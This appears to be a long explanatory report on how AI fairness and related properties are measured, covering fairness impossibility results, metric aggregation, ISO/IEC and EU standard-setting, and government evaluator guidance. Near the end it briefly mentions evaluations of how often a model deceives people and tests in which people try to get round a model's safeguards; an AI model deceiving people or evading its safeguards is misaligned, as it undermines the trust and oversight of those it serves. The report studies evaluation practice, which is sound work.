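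Bell and colleagues then looked for fair selections of people in five real datasets. For loan defaults in Taiwan, where men and women had similar base rates, they could satisfy all three criteria however many people they selected. For a German exam in Ukraine, where the outcome was about three times as common among rural students as among urban ones, they found no solution. The search program had access to the true outcomes when it picked people, so the experiment shows that fair selections often exist. Training a model to find them before the outcomes are known is harder.

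COMPAS itself is a more realistic test. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reports that Chouldechova changed how the scores were interpreted so that they were wrong equally often about Black and white defendants. The predictive value stayed at 59 per cent for white defendants and rose from 63 to 69 per cent for Black defendants. People who agree to accept near-equality would still have to agree on a threshold, because the revised version would be fair by every measure in the dispute if they tolerated a ten-point difference, but not if they tolerated only five.

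### Choosing by the harm at stake

Another approach is to ask what happens to the people a system gets wrong. Chouldechova imagines a rule that gives high-risk defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the average penalties of the two groups then differ by

(maximum penalty − minimum penalty) × (difference in FPR).

If the two penalties differed by a year, Black defendants who would not reoffend would receive about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants who would not reoffend, given COMPAS's error rates. This is a good reason to compare false positive rates when a flag brings punishment. When a flag brings help, the people harmed are those who needed it but were not flagged. Bell and colleagues give the example of a school that predicts which pupils will fail ninth grade so that it can offer them tutoring. The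 school has more reason to compare false negative rates.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, object to equalising error rates at all. If risk is distributed differently in two groups, even a perfect estimate of each person's risk will usually produce unequal error rates. Equalising them can mean treating some low-risk people as high-risk, or the reverse. Corbett-Davies and Goel would usually prefer to estimate risk as accurately as possible and apply one cut-off to everybody, even if the estimates must take account of sex or race. For example, a woman usually poses a lower risk of future violence than a man with a comparable record, so a score that ignores sex overstates her risk.

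They do not think calibration is enough either. A bank could score applicants by neighbourhood alone and ignore their income and credit history. Even if the scores were calibrated, the bank could still deny loans to creditworthy people from minority groups who live in poorer areas.

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that most of these criteria are not necessary for fairness. Hedden imagines people who each carry a coin with a known chance of landing heads, and a program that uses only that chance to predict the result. Nobody could reasonably call the program unfair, yet its error rates can differ between two rooms if the people in them happen to have different mixes of coins. In a reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, other researchers accept that the criteria are not always necessary but argue that Hedden's example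 is unlike most automated decision systems in use.

The coin example is convincing when information is perfect, but courts have imperfect information about defendants. As Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge, American police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences. Arrests are therefore a biased proxy for crime, and a score trained on them can overstate Black defendants' risk. A single cut-off would then build this error into every decision. The equation connecting the metrics would still hold, because it applies to any outcome someone chooses to count.

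Following the advice to choose by context also takes time and knowledge, which practitioners may lack. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners whose work covered 23 countries. Some at first confused fairness with accuracy. Participants complained of unclear definitions and little support for choosing metrics, and their teams often put fairness behind model performance and deadlines. The sample is too small to show how common these problems are, but the paper also cites a survey of 267 practitioners that found academic fairness metrics hard to apply in practice.

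### Changing the problem

Green (2021) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that the dilemma arises because researchers look only at the moment of decision. Green proposes reducing both the social inequalities that lead to different base rates and the harm that unfavourable decisions cause. For instance, unequal false positive rates would matter much less if a high-risk score led to a reminder about a court date instead of a stay in jail.

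The theorems are consistent with this, since equal base rates are one of their exceptions. They also assume that base rates are fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops that assumption and lets people change their behavior in response to the system. Green's proposal is probably the better long-term policy, but inequality takes a long time to reduce, and judges need a rule for interpreting the score in the meantime.

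### Systems that write and draw

Evaluators can count false positives in COMPAS scores because each score is a prediction that later events can confirm or refute. A cover letter written by a chatbot contains no such prediction, so there are no false positives to count. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) describes the measures that researchers use instead. Some count how often a system associates "engineer" with male pronouns, and others check how its output changes when a prompt uses "he" instead of "she". Such results often don't show who is worse off, or by how much.

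Truong and colleagues propose that evaluators first state what benefit or harm they are measuring (*b*). They then separate the facts about a person that may justify a difference in treatment (*d*) from those that may not (*s*). A system is fair if people with the same *d* have the same prospects whatever their *s*:

*F*(*b* | *s*, *d*) = *F*(*b* | *s*′, *d*),

where *F* is the distribution of benefits and harms, and *s* and *s*′ are any two groups. For cover letters, *b* could be the quality of the letter, *d* the applicant's experience and *s* the applicant's sex.

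Some of the older criteria fit the same formula. If *b* is a high-risk score and *d* is whether the person actually reoffends, the formula requires equal error rates. Two evaluators who accept the formula might still disagree about what belongs in *d*, such as whether a career break to raise children should affect the letter. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not settle such questions, though evaluators who use it must answer them openly.

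### Combining metrics into one score

An organisation that cannot decide between metrics may want to combine them. Suppose one system scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.6 for fairness, and another scores 0.8 for both.

| Weights (accuracy, fairness) | System scoring 0.9 and 0.6 | System scoring 0.8 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | **0.84** | 0.80 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75 | **0.80** |

The more accurate system ranks higher whenever accuracy has more than two-thirds of the weight. Arithmetic can rule out some systems whatever the weights are. For example, a system scoring 0.7 on both measures would rank below the one scoring 0.8 on both. But arithmetic alone cannot determine which of the two systems in the table is better.

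The scales matter as well as the weights. If guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, an evaluator might reasonably rescale accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. The accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 then become 0.8 and 0.6, and with equal weights the two systems tie, even though neither system has changed.

*Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues, 2023) describes how Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy AI for safety-critical systems, tried to make these choices systematically. Evaluators arrange the attributes of trustworthiness in a tree, choose a measure for each and convert the results to a scale from 0 to 1 that reflects how satisfied stakeholders would be. They then combine the values into an overall score.

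Mattioli and colleagues point out that a weighted sum assumes the attributes are independent, when they often interact. They suggest the *Choquet integral*, a formula that can also give weights to combinations of attributes. With two attributes, it takes the lower score and adds a fraction of the difference between the two. That fraction can depend on which attribute scores higher. If it is 0.3 when accuracy is higher, the system scoring 0.9 on accuracy and 0.6 on fairness gets 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.69, and the one scoring 0.8 on both stays at 0.8. High accuracy therefore makes up for less of the poor fairness than it would in an equally weighted sum.

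The extra flexibility means somebody has to make more choices. With ten attributes, the full version of the formula needs 1,022 weights, one for every combination except the empty and complete ones. In 2023 the programme still described the aggregation step as "work in progress". Its method represents the decision-makers' preferences, so a manufacturer and a safety auditor could both apply it correctly and rank the same systems differently.

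## How do formal standards bodies reach agreement on AI measures?

A manufacturer and a safety auditor who rank the same systems differently could negotiate a common rule in a committee. Engineers have done this for more than a century, for things such as screw threads and electrical plugs. The result is a *standard*, a published document that describes an agreed way to make, do or measure something. Most standards are voluntary, but buyers write them into contracts and lawmakers sometimes attach legal benefits to following them.

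The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish many of the best-known international standards and run a joint committee on AI. Their members are national bodies, such as the British Standards Institution. In a joint committee, each country has one delegation and one vote.

### What counts as consensus

The current ISO/IEC rules (2026) define consensus as general agreement with an "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important stakeholder group. The committee must also try to consider everyone's views and reconcile conflicting arguments. Consensus need not be unanimous.

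The committee's leaders judge whether the committee has reached agreement. An objection can count as sustained opposition only if someone raises it at a minuted meeting and an important part of the interests concerned maintains it. The leaders decide case by case which interests are concerned. They must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, but if they fail, they may still proceed with the draft. The objectors can appeal.

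Suppose organisations of disabled people reject a fairness measure that everybody else on the committee accepts. The committee's leaders could decide that these organisations are too small a part of the interests concerned, record the objection and continue. The committee would then have reached consensus under the rules, even if the people most affected by the measure still opposed it.

### From proposal to publication

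A new international standard normally goes through six stages. The "participating members" in the table are the countries that have chosen to take an active part in a committee's work.

| Stage | What happens | What the draft needs to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote on whether to start work, usually over 12 weeks | Two-thirds of those voting, with at least four or five countries supplying experts |
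| Preparatory | Experts in a working group write a draft | Consensus in the group |
| Committee | National bodies comment for at least eight weeks, and the committee answers every comment | Consensus among participating members, as judged by the chair |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote over 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
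| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final text over six weeks | The same as at the enquiry stage |
| Publication | ISO and IEC staff correct errors and publish the standard | Nothing further |

A committee's chair may skip the committee stage if the experts already agree, and a draft that passes the enquiry vote without needing technical changes can go straight to publication. ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, although a committee can ask for one extension of up to a year.

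Under the two voting conditions, countries that did little of the drafting can decide the outcome. Suppose 26 participating members vote on a draft, 18 for and 8 against. The draft has 69 per cent support, which is more than two-thirds, but it fails because 31 per cent of the votes are negative. If ten countries outside the committee's active membership also vote for it, only 8 of the 36 votes, or 22 per cent, are negative, and it passes.

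When ISO and IEC count votes on a draft standard, they exclude abstentions and negative votes that lack technical comments. The rule is sensible for a draft about plugs, since it makes objectors explain what is wrong. It is more awkward for a country that thinks a bias metric protects the wrong people, because the country has to express a disagreement about values in technical terms. If the country and the committee's leaders cannot agree on whether its comments are technical, the dispute goes to the management board of ISO or IEC.

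International votes can hide disagreements within a country, because each national body has to take account of the interests in its country and then present a single position. If a country's manufacturers favour a measure and its consumer groups oppose it, the country still casts one vote. ISO/IEC encourage national bodies to abstain when there is no consensus at home, but this also hides the disagreement, because abstentions are not counted.

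### Documents for partial agreement

A committee that cannot agree on a full standard can publish something weaker.

| Document | When a committee uses it | Can it set requirements? | Final vote of participating members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical specification | The subject is still developing, or a draft standard has failed | Yes | Two-thirds |
| Publicly available specification | The market needs something urgently | Yes | Simple majority |
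| Technical report | The committee wants to share information, such as the state of the art | No, and it cannot make recommendations either | Simple majority |

ISO/IEC rules allow competing technical specifications, provided none conflicts with an existing international standard. Two groups with rival ways of testing explainability could therefore both publish their methods under the ISO/IEC name. This is useful while researchers are still comparing methods, but a buyer who asks for "an ISO/IEC method" would not know which one a supplier had used.

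### Weighted votes and individual votes

The European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, have national members, as ISO and IEC do, but they give larger countries more weight in formal votes instead of counting all members equally, as an ISO/IEC joint committee does. Germany's vote in CEN, for example, counts for more than Luxembourg's.

At the IEEE, a professional association for engineers, each standard has a ballot group made up of individuals, or in some projects companies, rather than countries. At least three-quarters of the group must return a ballot, and at least three-quarters of those voting yes or no must approve the draft. Organisers also classify voters by interest, such as producers and users, to prevent any one from dominating. An engineer can therefore oppose a draft without first persuading a national delegation, but people without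 the time or money to take part have no delegation to represent them.

### What the committees have agreed

Standards bodies have published documents on several contested properties of AI systems. Most of these documents define the property and describe ways to assess it, but leave the choice of measure and the pass mark to the reader.

The 2021 ISO/IEC technical report on bias, TR 24027, describes several fairness metrics, including *equalised odds* (the equal error rates from the COMPAS dispute) and *demographic parity*, which requires a system to select the same share of each group. Because it is a technical report, it cannot require anyone to use a particular one. These two metrics usually conflict when base rates differ between groups, so a company could report whichever makes its system look better and correctly state that the metric came from an ISO/IEC document.

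ISO and IEC define *robustness*, roughly, as a system's ability to maintain its performance when circumstances change. Their 2021 report on the robustness of neural networks, TR 24029-1, covers three kinds of method. Testers can measure how accuracy changes on altered inputs, try the system in realistic conditions, or prove mathematically that no change below a certain size will alter its answer. ISO and IEC published a full standard on such proofs in 2023. It gives evaluators a shared procedure, but they still have to decide how large a change the system must withstand. A limit that suits a program for sorting holiday photographs could be far too low for one that reads road signs.

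The committees chose technical specifications for explainability and controllability, and neither document reduces its property to one number that every developer must report. TS 6254, on explainability, describes methods for showing people which factors influenced a result, and covers the different objectives that users, developers and regulators may have. TS 8200, on controllability, covers whether a person or another system can intervene in what an AI system is doing, including how control passes from the machine to a person and how engineers can check that the transfer works.

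IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, goes further by prescribing a scale from 0 to 5, which it applies separately to different audiences, including users and accident investigators. For a user, a low level requires basic information about how the system works, while a middle level requires the system to explain its most recent action when asked. Companies that use the scale can compare their results more easily than companies that choose their own explanations. The developer, the buyer or a regulator must still decide which level a care robot or a delivery robot needs.

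The most detailed list of metrics comes from ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing. *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) describes an ETSI technical report, TR 104 180, that gives formulas for 18 measures of data quality. The measures cover basic quality, such as whether data is complete and accurate, as well as usability, fairness and privacy.

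The ETSI report tests the metrics on two public datasets. Sensor readings from aircraft engines did well, but US census data used to predict people's incomes did not. About 31 per cent of the men in the census data were high earners, compared with 11 per cent of the women, and the report treats this gap as a warning sign of bias. The combination of age, race, sex and country was also enough to single out some individuals.

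The income gap could appear even in correctly recorded data. If men in the population really were more likely to have high incomes, an accurate dataset would show the gap too, and could score well for accuracy and badly for fairness because of it. The formulas make the choice easier to see, but a user would still have to decide whether the data should match the world as it is or help to train a model that does not repeat its inequalities.

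| Document | Does it define the property? | What does it do about metrics? | Does it set a threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24027, bias | Yes | Describes several candidates | No |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, robustness | Yes | Describes three kinds of method | No |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254, explainability | Yes | Describes methods of explanation | No |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200, controllability | Yes | Describes what to check | No |
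| IEEE 7001, transparency | Yes, for each audience | Prescribes a scale | No, users of the standard choose a level |
| ETSI TR 104 180, data quality | Yes | Gives 18 formulas | Only warning signs |

In these six documents, agreement is strongest on definitions and weakest on thresholds. The voting rules probably encourage this. Supporters of rival metrics can all vote for a document that lists every metric, but if the committee chose one, just over a quarter of the votes could block the document.

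Standards bodies also have a good technical reason to leave thresholds open. These documents cover AI systems in general, and the right fairness metric depends on whether a system offers tutoring or recommends jail, so a single pass mark would be arbitrary. This reason is less convincing when a standard covers a narrower set of uses and has legal effect, as in the European Union.

### Europe's request for legal standards

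The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists examples such as programs that sort job applications, score exams or assess loan applications. The law states these duties in general terms. For instance, Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't give a formula for accuracy or a minimum score.

Since 1985, the EU has regulated many products by putting essential requirements in the law and leaving the technical details to standards. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, requests a standard, and recognised standards bodies write it. The Commission then reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. This makes it a *harmonised standard* with legal effect. A company that follows it gets a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that authorities presume the company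 meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company can choose another method, but must show that the method satisfies the law.

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. In May 2023, before the AI Act became law, the European Commission asked them for standards on subjects such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The original deadline was April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, but CEN and CENELEC missed it. The Commission updated the request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed.

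In October 2026, more than three years after the first request, CEN and CENELEC published one of the requested standards. It covers quality management systems, meaning how organisations that provide AI organise their work. The others were still in development. The Commission must also cite the new standard before it has legal effect.

The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation, met the AI Act's requirements for quality management. It decided that the standard was unsuitable, partly because of "foundational differences" between the two documents' concepts of risk.

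ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. A company selling a CV-sorting program could reasonably list a lost customer as a risk under ISO's definition, but the AI Act addresses harm to applicants whom the program wrongly rejects. The international committee had agreed on a definition, but it did not suit the purpose of the European law.

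### How specific are the drafts?

Outsiders cannot easily find out how far JTC 21's drafts specify metrics. CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with the bodies that take part, and the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) states that all ongoing projects are confidential. The public can comment on a finished draft during an enquiry, but by then the committee has already made many of its choices.

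In February 2025, two months before the original deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards, according to the Commission's reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. They found problems with the standards' structure and scope, the level of detail in the technical requirements, and how the standards worked together. The Commission did not specify in its reply whether the requirements were too vague or too detailed.

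The checklist the officials used suggests that vagueness was at least part of the problem. It calls for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and for reproducible tests that show objectively whether a product complies. A draft that only listed five fairness metrics would probably fail both conditions, because a company could pick one after seeing its results.

This makes the European task much harder than writing most of the ISO/IEC documents. Those committees could leave the choice of metric open and still publish something useful. If JTC 21 does the same, a company might gain legal protection without meeting any particular standard of fairness or accuracy. If it chooses metrics and thresholds, it has to settle disagreements that the international committees avoided. It is unclear how much of the delay this explains, since the Commission refers only to "challenges" within the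 committee.

### Moving the deadline

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In July, with the standards still missing, EU lawmakers amended the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

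According to the amendment, the date was postponed not only because standards were late but also because of delays in setting up national authorities and providing other guidance, and keeping the original date would have significantly raised costs. Still, the postponement shows how much the law had come to depend on voluntary standards. Companies could legally have complied without harmonised standards, but each would have had to decide for itself what level of accuracy was "appropriate", and authorities in different countries might have disagreed with its decision.

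The AI Act also lets the Commission write the technical rules itself, as *common specifications*, when suitable standards are not available. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so and was considering guidance instead. By October 2026, it had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It refers developers of these models to a code of practice, which does not give a presumption of conformity.

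In October 2026 the Commission proposed a wider reform of European standard-setting. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the proposal would set clearer deadlines and let companies rely on interim documents while committees finish the full standards. Other standards organisations could help with urgent or specialised work, and common specifications would remain as a fallback. The Commission estimates that these changes would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four.

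That would be a large improvement, but a committee that started in May 2023 and took four years would still finish in May 2027, two years after the first AI deadline. Faster procedures also do little to resolve a disagreement about which errors matter most. Interim documents may be more useful here, because companies could try out a measure before it became part of a lasting standard, provided somebody collected the results and revised the measure.

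The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to approve the proposal. Standards committees would still make the decisions in ordinary cases, but the Commission would have more influence when a committee could not agree, because it could fall back on common specifications.

### Who should decide?

Harmonised standards have provoked a dispute about who makes these choices. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about the AI standards. It argued that a few large companies dominated the work and that the public could not tell whom the experts represented. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, require consultants to name their clients, and make minutes and working documents public.

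The complaint relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In a 2024 case, it found an overriding public interest in disclosing the harmonised standards at issue. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that the process of writing them should therefore be open too.

The Commission disagreed. It accepts that the public must have access to a harmonised standard once it has legal effect, but says that drafts and minutes are not yet law. It also argues that publishing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. Distinguishing drafts from final standards is a reasonable reading of the judgments, but it does not fully answer the democratic objection, because people who see only the final text cannot tell who argued for a metric or which alternatives the committee rejected.

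*The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (Cofone, 2026) makes the broader criticism that companies increasingly set the standards for measuring their own systems. An AI company has the same conflict of interest when it defines AGI.

Defenders reply that committees need people who understand the technology. Writing on behalf of CEN and CENELEC in *Bridging legislation and innovation*, Amirifar and Collot say European standards are key to putting the AI Act into practice. The Commission adds that companies will be the main users of the standards. If the Commission applied its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to JTC 21, AI providers could not take part, and the committee would lose much of its technical expertise.

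This is a good argument against excluding companies, but a weaker one against naming them. A committee could include an engineer from a large AI company and still disclose the engineer's employer. Under CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct, however, participants who use information from outside the official minutes should not reveal another participant's identity or affiliation without consent. This privacy may help people speak freely and compromise, but it makes the balance of interests hard to check.

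The two sides disagree about how much influence industry has. In March 2025, JTC 21's group on inclusiveness sent the committee's experts a questionnaire. According to the Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. That seems to contradict the claim that companies dominate.

The evidence is weak, though. The Commission holds no official statistics, the membership list does not give professional affiliations, and the questionnaire results are on a platform that requires a login. An "independent" expert might also work for corporate clients, which is why the complaint asked consultants to name their clients. The number of experts is also a poor measure of influence, since someone who attends every meeting and writes the draft can have more effect than ten people who comment occasionally.

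Groups that represent the public do take part in the process. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group on risk management and quality management standards. The trade union confederation leads the inclusiveness group, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group.

The EU helps to pay for this. On average, ANEC receives €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, not only AI, and the trade union confederation receives €366,000. The Commission acknowledges that such organisations still struggle with the length of the process, the cost of taking part and a lack of specialist skills. National standards bodies cast the formal votes, so a consumer group may also have to persuade members in many countries to back its position.

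Defenders can also point to checks outside the committee. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21's work as observers, and CEN (2026) reports that the Commission has permanent access to the committee's drafts. The public can comment during the enquiry, and the Commission can refuse to cite a standard that does not protect people as the law requires. Member states and the European Parliament can formally object to a standard after the Commission cites it.

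These checks are better at catching a standard that clearly breaks the law than at choosing between several lawful measures. The Commission says it has no power to interfere with the technical content of a standard that was properly developed and meets the law's requirements. The dispute therefore depends on which decisions count as technical.

Statisticians should decide how many applicants a tester needs to estimate a CV-sorting program's error rate, because that is a technical question. Choosing whether to compare false negative rates or the share of each group that gets an interview is partly a decision about what fairness means. Setting the largest acceptable gap between groups is mostly a value judgement. The case for leaving decisions to experts is therefore strongest for testing methods and weakest for thresholds, although experts can still advise on the drawbacks of a particular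 threshold.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry into the complaint in September 2025. Anjinho (2025) asked how the Commission monitored the standards bodies and what it would do about inadequate standards. In April 2026, after receiving the reply, Anjinho (2026) called for a meeting about whether the Commission could legally require more transparency.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration by the Commission. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) credits the Commission with taking concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewing their work properly before approving it, and making efforts to involve civil society more.

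In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to use the means it has to encourage standards bodies to make their procedures more transparent, and made several non-binding suggestions for doing so. The Commission had earlier replied that the bodies' rules of procedure were internal matters for private organisations, but its October proposal for reform would introduce transparency requirements. If lawmakers keep those requirements, standards bodies could no longer treat openness as a purely internal choice.

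## What have government evaluators agreed on, and what have they left open?

Government agencies that test AI systems have been trying to agree on how to measure them, though they started with little in common. In *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) listed a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods" among the obstacles to managing AI risk. NIST also warned that people can game a metric or rely on it in unexpected ways, and that a metric can oversimplify a harm or ignore differences between affected groups.

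NIST left open how much risk organisations should accept, arguing that the acceptable level depends heavily on how people use a system and will probably change over time. It said organisations should choose a reasonable level themselves where no law or professional guideline sets one. But in extreme cases, such as when severe harm is already occurring, it said developers should stop until they can manage the risk. NIST is now revising the framework.

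Since 2023, government evaluators have agreed on a good deal about how to run and report a test, but much less about what to test for. Their shared guidance contains no pass marks.

### A network of ten members

Much of this agreement comes from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States founded in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In late 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which coordinates the network in 2026, describes the change as a new focus on the science behind evaluations. The new name also drops "safety", whose meaning the members would have had to negotiate, although AISI does not give that as a reason.

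In December 2025 the members met researchers and companies in San Diego, alongside NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out the eight areas of consensus and five open questions that the members published two months later. The right-hand column below shows how much each area leaves for the evaluator to decide.

| Area of consensus | What evaluators should do | What they still have to decide |
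|---|---|---|
| Objectives | State the purpose before testing | What the purpose is |
| Transparency | Report methods so that others can repeat them | What to withhold for security |
| Test conditions | Match them to the purpose | Whether to test a model at its best or in ordinary use |
| Quality assurance | Look for errors, for example by reading transcripts | How many checks to make |
| Separate reporting | Describe each evaluation on its own | How much weight each result deserves |
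| Headline findings | Make them clear to non-specialists | Which findings matter most |
| Validity | Report uncertainty and test under realistic conditions | How much evidence is enough |
| Languages and cultures | Consider how performance varies between them | Which ones to include |

Few people would object to anything in the middle column, which is partly why ten members could accept it. The list is still useful, because evaluators often fail to do these things. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman complain that evaluators often do not state precisely what they measured, and that some benchmark reports omit even basic error bars. All three work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced AI.

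NIST calls the consensus "preliminary" in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), and adds that CAISI will continue to argue for American interests in the network. The members did not put the list of consensus areas through the kind of formal ballot that ISO and IEC use.

The five open questions are harder:

- Should evaluators start from a *risk model*, a theory of how the property they measure could lead to real harm?
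- What should they do first when time and money are short?
- Which information should they publish, and which should they keep secret?
- How flexible should templates for reports be?
- How should they test a complete AI system, and not just the model inside it?

By July 2026, when the network met again in Seoul, members had published papers on three of these, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except about material that could help an attacker, such as test questions on biological weapons. Singapore's institute described how to test whole systems in realistic conditions, combining fixed rules, AI judges and human reviewers. France's institute recommended starting with quick, cheap tests and testing further only if those find something. These are the views of individual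 members and do not commit the others.

### What should an evaluator do before testing?

The network's first guidance document, *Best Practice*, also appeared in July. It is for organisations that test other people's models using existing automated benchmarks, in which a program or another AI model grades the answers. The network asks these evaluators to first decide why they are testing, for example to compare several models or to assess whether one could help hackers.

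Evaluators should then define the construct precisely, tie the definition to a procedure, and state what it leaves out. If the construct has several parts, they should measure each one separately or at least prevent one from distorting another. For instance, a test of scientific knowledge that uses long, convoluted questions may really be testing reading comprehension.

For construct validity, evaluators should explain why their tasks and metric suit the definition, how the benchmark relates to real uses, how it compares with other tests of similar things and where it falls short. They should also consider whether they want to predict a real outcome or measure an abstract concept. This is close to what Wallach and colleagues wanted from systematisation, and ten governments now recommend it. But the network does not supply the definitions, so an evaluator who wants to measure "reasoning" must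 still decide what reasoning is.

The hiring example in *Best Practice* suggests that businesses are likely to make such choices. A program that screens job applicants can aim for high *recall*, missing few strong candidates, or high *precision*, selecting few weak ones. The network advises considering the objectives of the business. A strong candidate rejected by the program might prefer a different metric, but the example does not cover what applicants want.

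The network warns that evaluators who decide to grade by machine may drift towards constructs that a machine can score easily, "unintentionally privileging proxy measures over the construct of genuine interest". For example, a program can more easily check whether a chatbot named the right drug than whether it explained the side effects kindly to a frightened patient. The network therefore asks evaluators to treat automated grading as a deliberate choice and to check the grades against human judgements on a representative sample.

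Comparing a machine's grades with people's helps evaluators check the grader, but it doesn't help them choose which construct to measure. If people and the machine agree about which answers name the right drug, the grading is sound, but the score still doesn't measure kindness.

### Same guidance, different scores

*Best Practice* is more specific about how to run a test. For example, evaluators often try different prompts to find out what a model can really do, which is called *capability elicitation*. They should not do this on the questions used for the final score, because the prompts they choose could suit only those questions. With 200 questions, they might use five to explore, 150 to adjust the prompts and 45 for the reported result.

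The network calls these proportions a rule of thumb. Some benchmarks may be too small to divide this way. If a model can answer half of all such questions, chance alone could move its score on 45 of them by 15 percentage points in either direction.

Even evaluators who follow the guidance closely can report very different numbers. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of answering each question correctly on each independent attempt, and the evaluators let it try every question five times.

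| Rule for counting a question | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Average the five attempts | 20% |
| Count it as solved if at least one attempt is right | 67% |
| Count it as solved if at least three attempts are right | 6% |

Somebody worried about a determined criminal would choose the second rule, since the criminal can keep trying, though he would also need a way to recognise the right answer. A company that wants dependable answers for customers would prefer the third. The network tells evaluators to choose the rule that fits their construct and to document it. This prevents confusion between the three scores but does not settle which one to call the model's ability.

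### Does agreement stop where the concepts are most disputed?

The exclusions in *Best Practice* seem to support this reading. The document leaves out:

- *agentic* evaluations, which test systems that use tools and take many steps on their own;
- *propensity* evaluations, which test how likely a model is to behave in a certain way;
- safeguard tests, in which people try to get round a model's protections;
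- *uplift* studies, which test how much AI adds to what people can do;
- expert assessments of whether a system can do specialised work at a professional level;
- "open-world" evaluations, an emerging field;
- how to build a new evaluation, and how to interpret the results of any evaluation.

Several of these are central to arguments about whether AI is safe. Propensity is one example, because before testing how often a model deceives people, an evaluator has to decide what makes a false statement a lie rather than a mistake or a guess. Interpretation is also likely to cause disputes, because somebody has to decide whether a score is good or bad.

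This interpretation explains the other exclusions less well. Agentic tests raise practical problems, such as building a secure environment where the agent can act without causing damage. Uplift studies need human participants, which makes them slow and expensive, but the basic idea of comparing people who have AI with people who don't is fairly clear. The network also has an ordinary reason for choosing automated evaluations, since new testing organisations will probably run them first. It may cover the missing areas later, and AISI reports that agentic capabilities will get particular attention next.

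The network built on a draft about benchmarks from CAISI, which is part of NIST. The draft has three parts: choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The network's document follows the first two and has no equivalent of the third. This gap does not prove that the members disagreed about analysis and reporting, because they had already agreed on several principles of reporting in February.

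Individual governments have gone further than the network by producing their own instruments. In July 2026 NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation, which will grade models in selected areas on data that only NIST holds (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes the tests as standardised and independent, with "blind" datasets. Developers cannot train their models on the questions because they cannot see them in advance.

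In October, Scale published DualChem, a benchmark to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it is the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with CAISSI, as CAISI is now called. Chemistry is probably one of the easier areas to agree on a construct in, because almost everyone opposes helping people make poison gas, while people who want to test a model for political bias have no such common ground.

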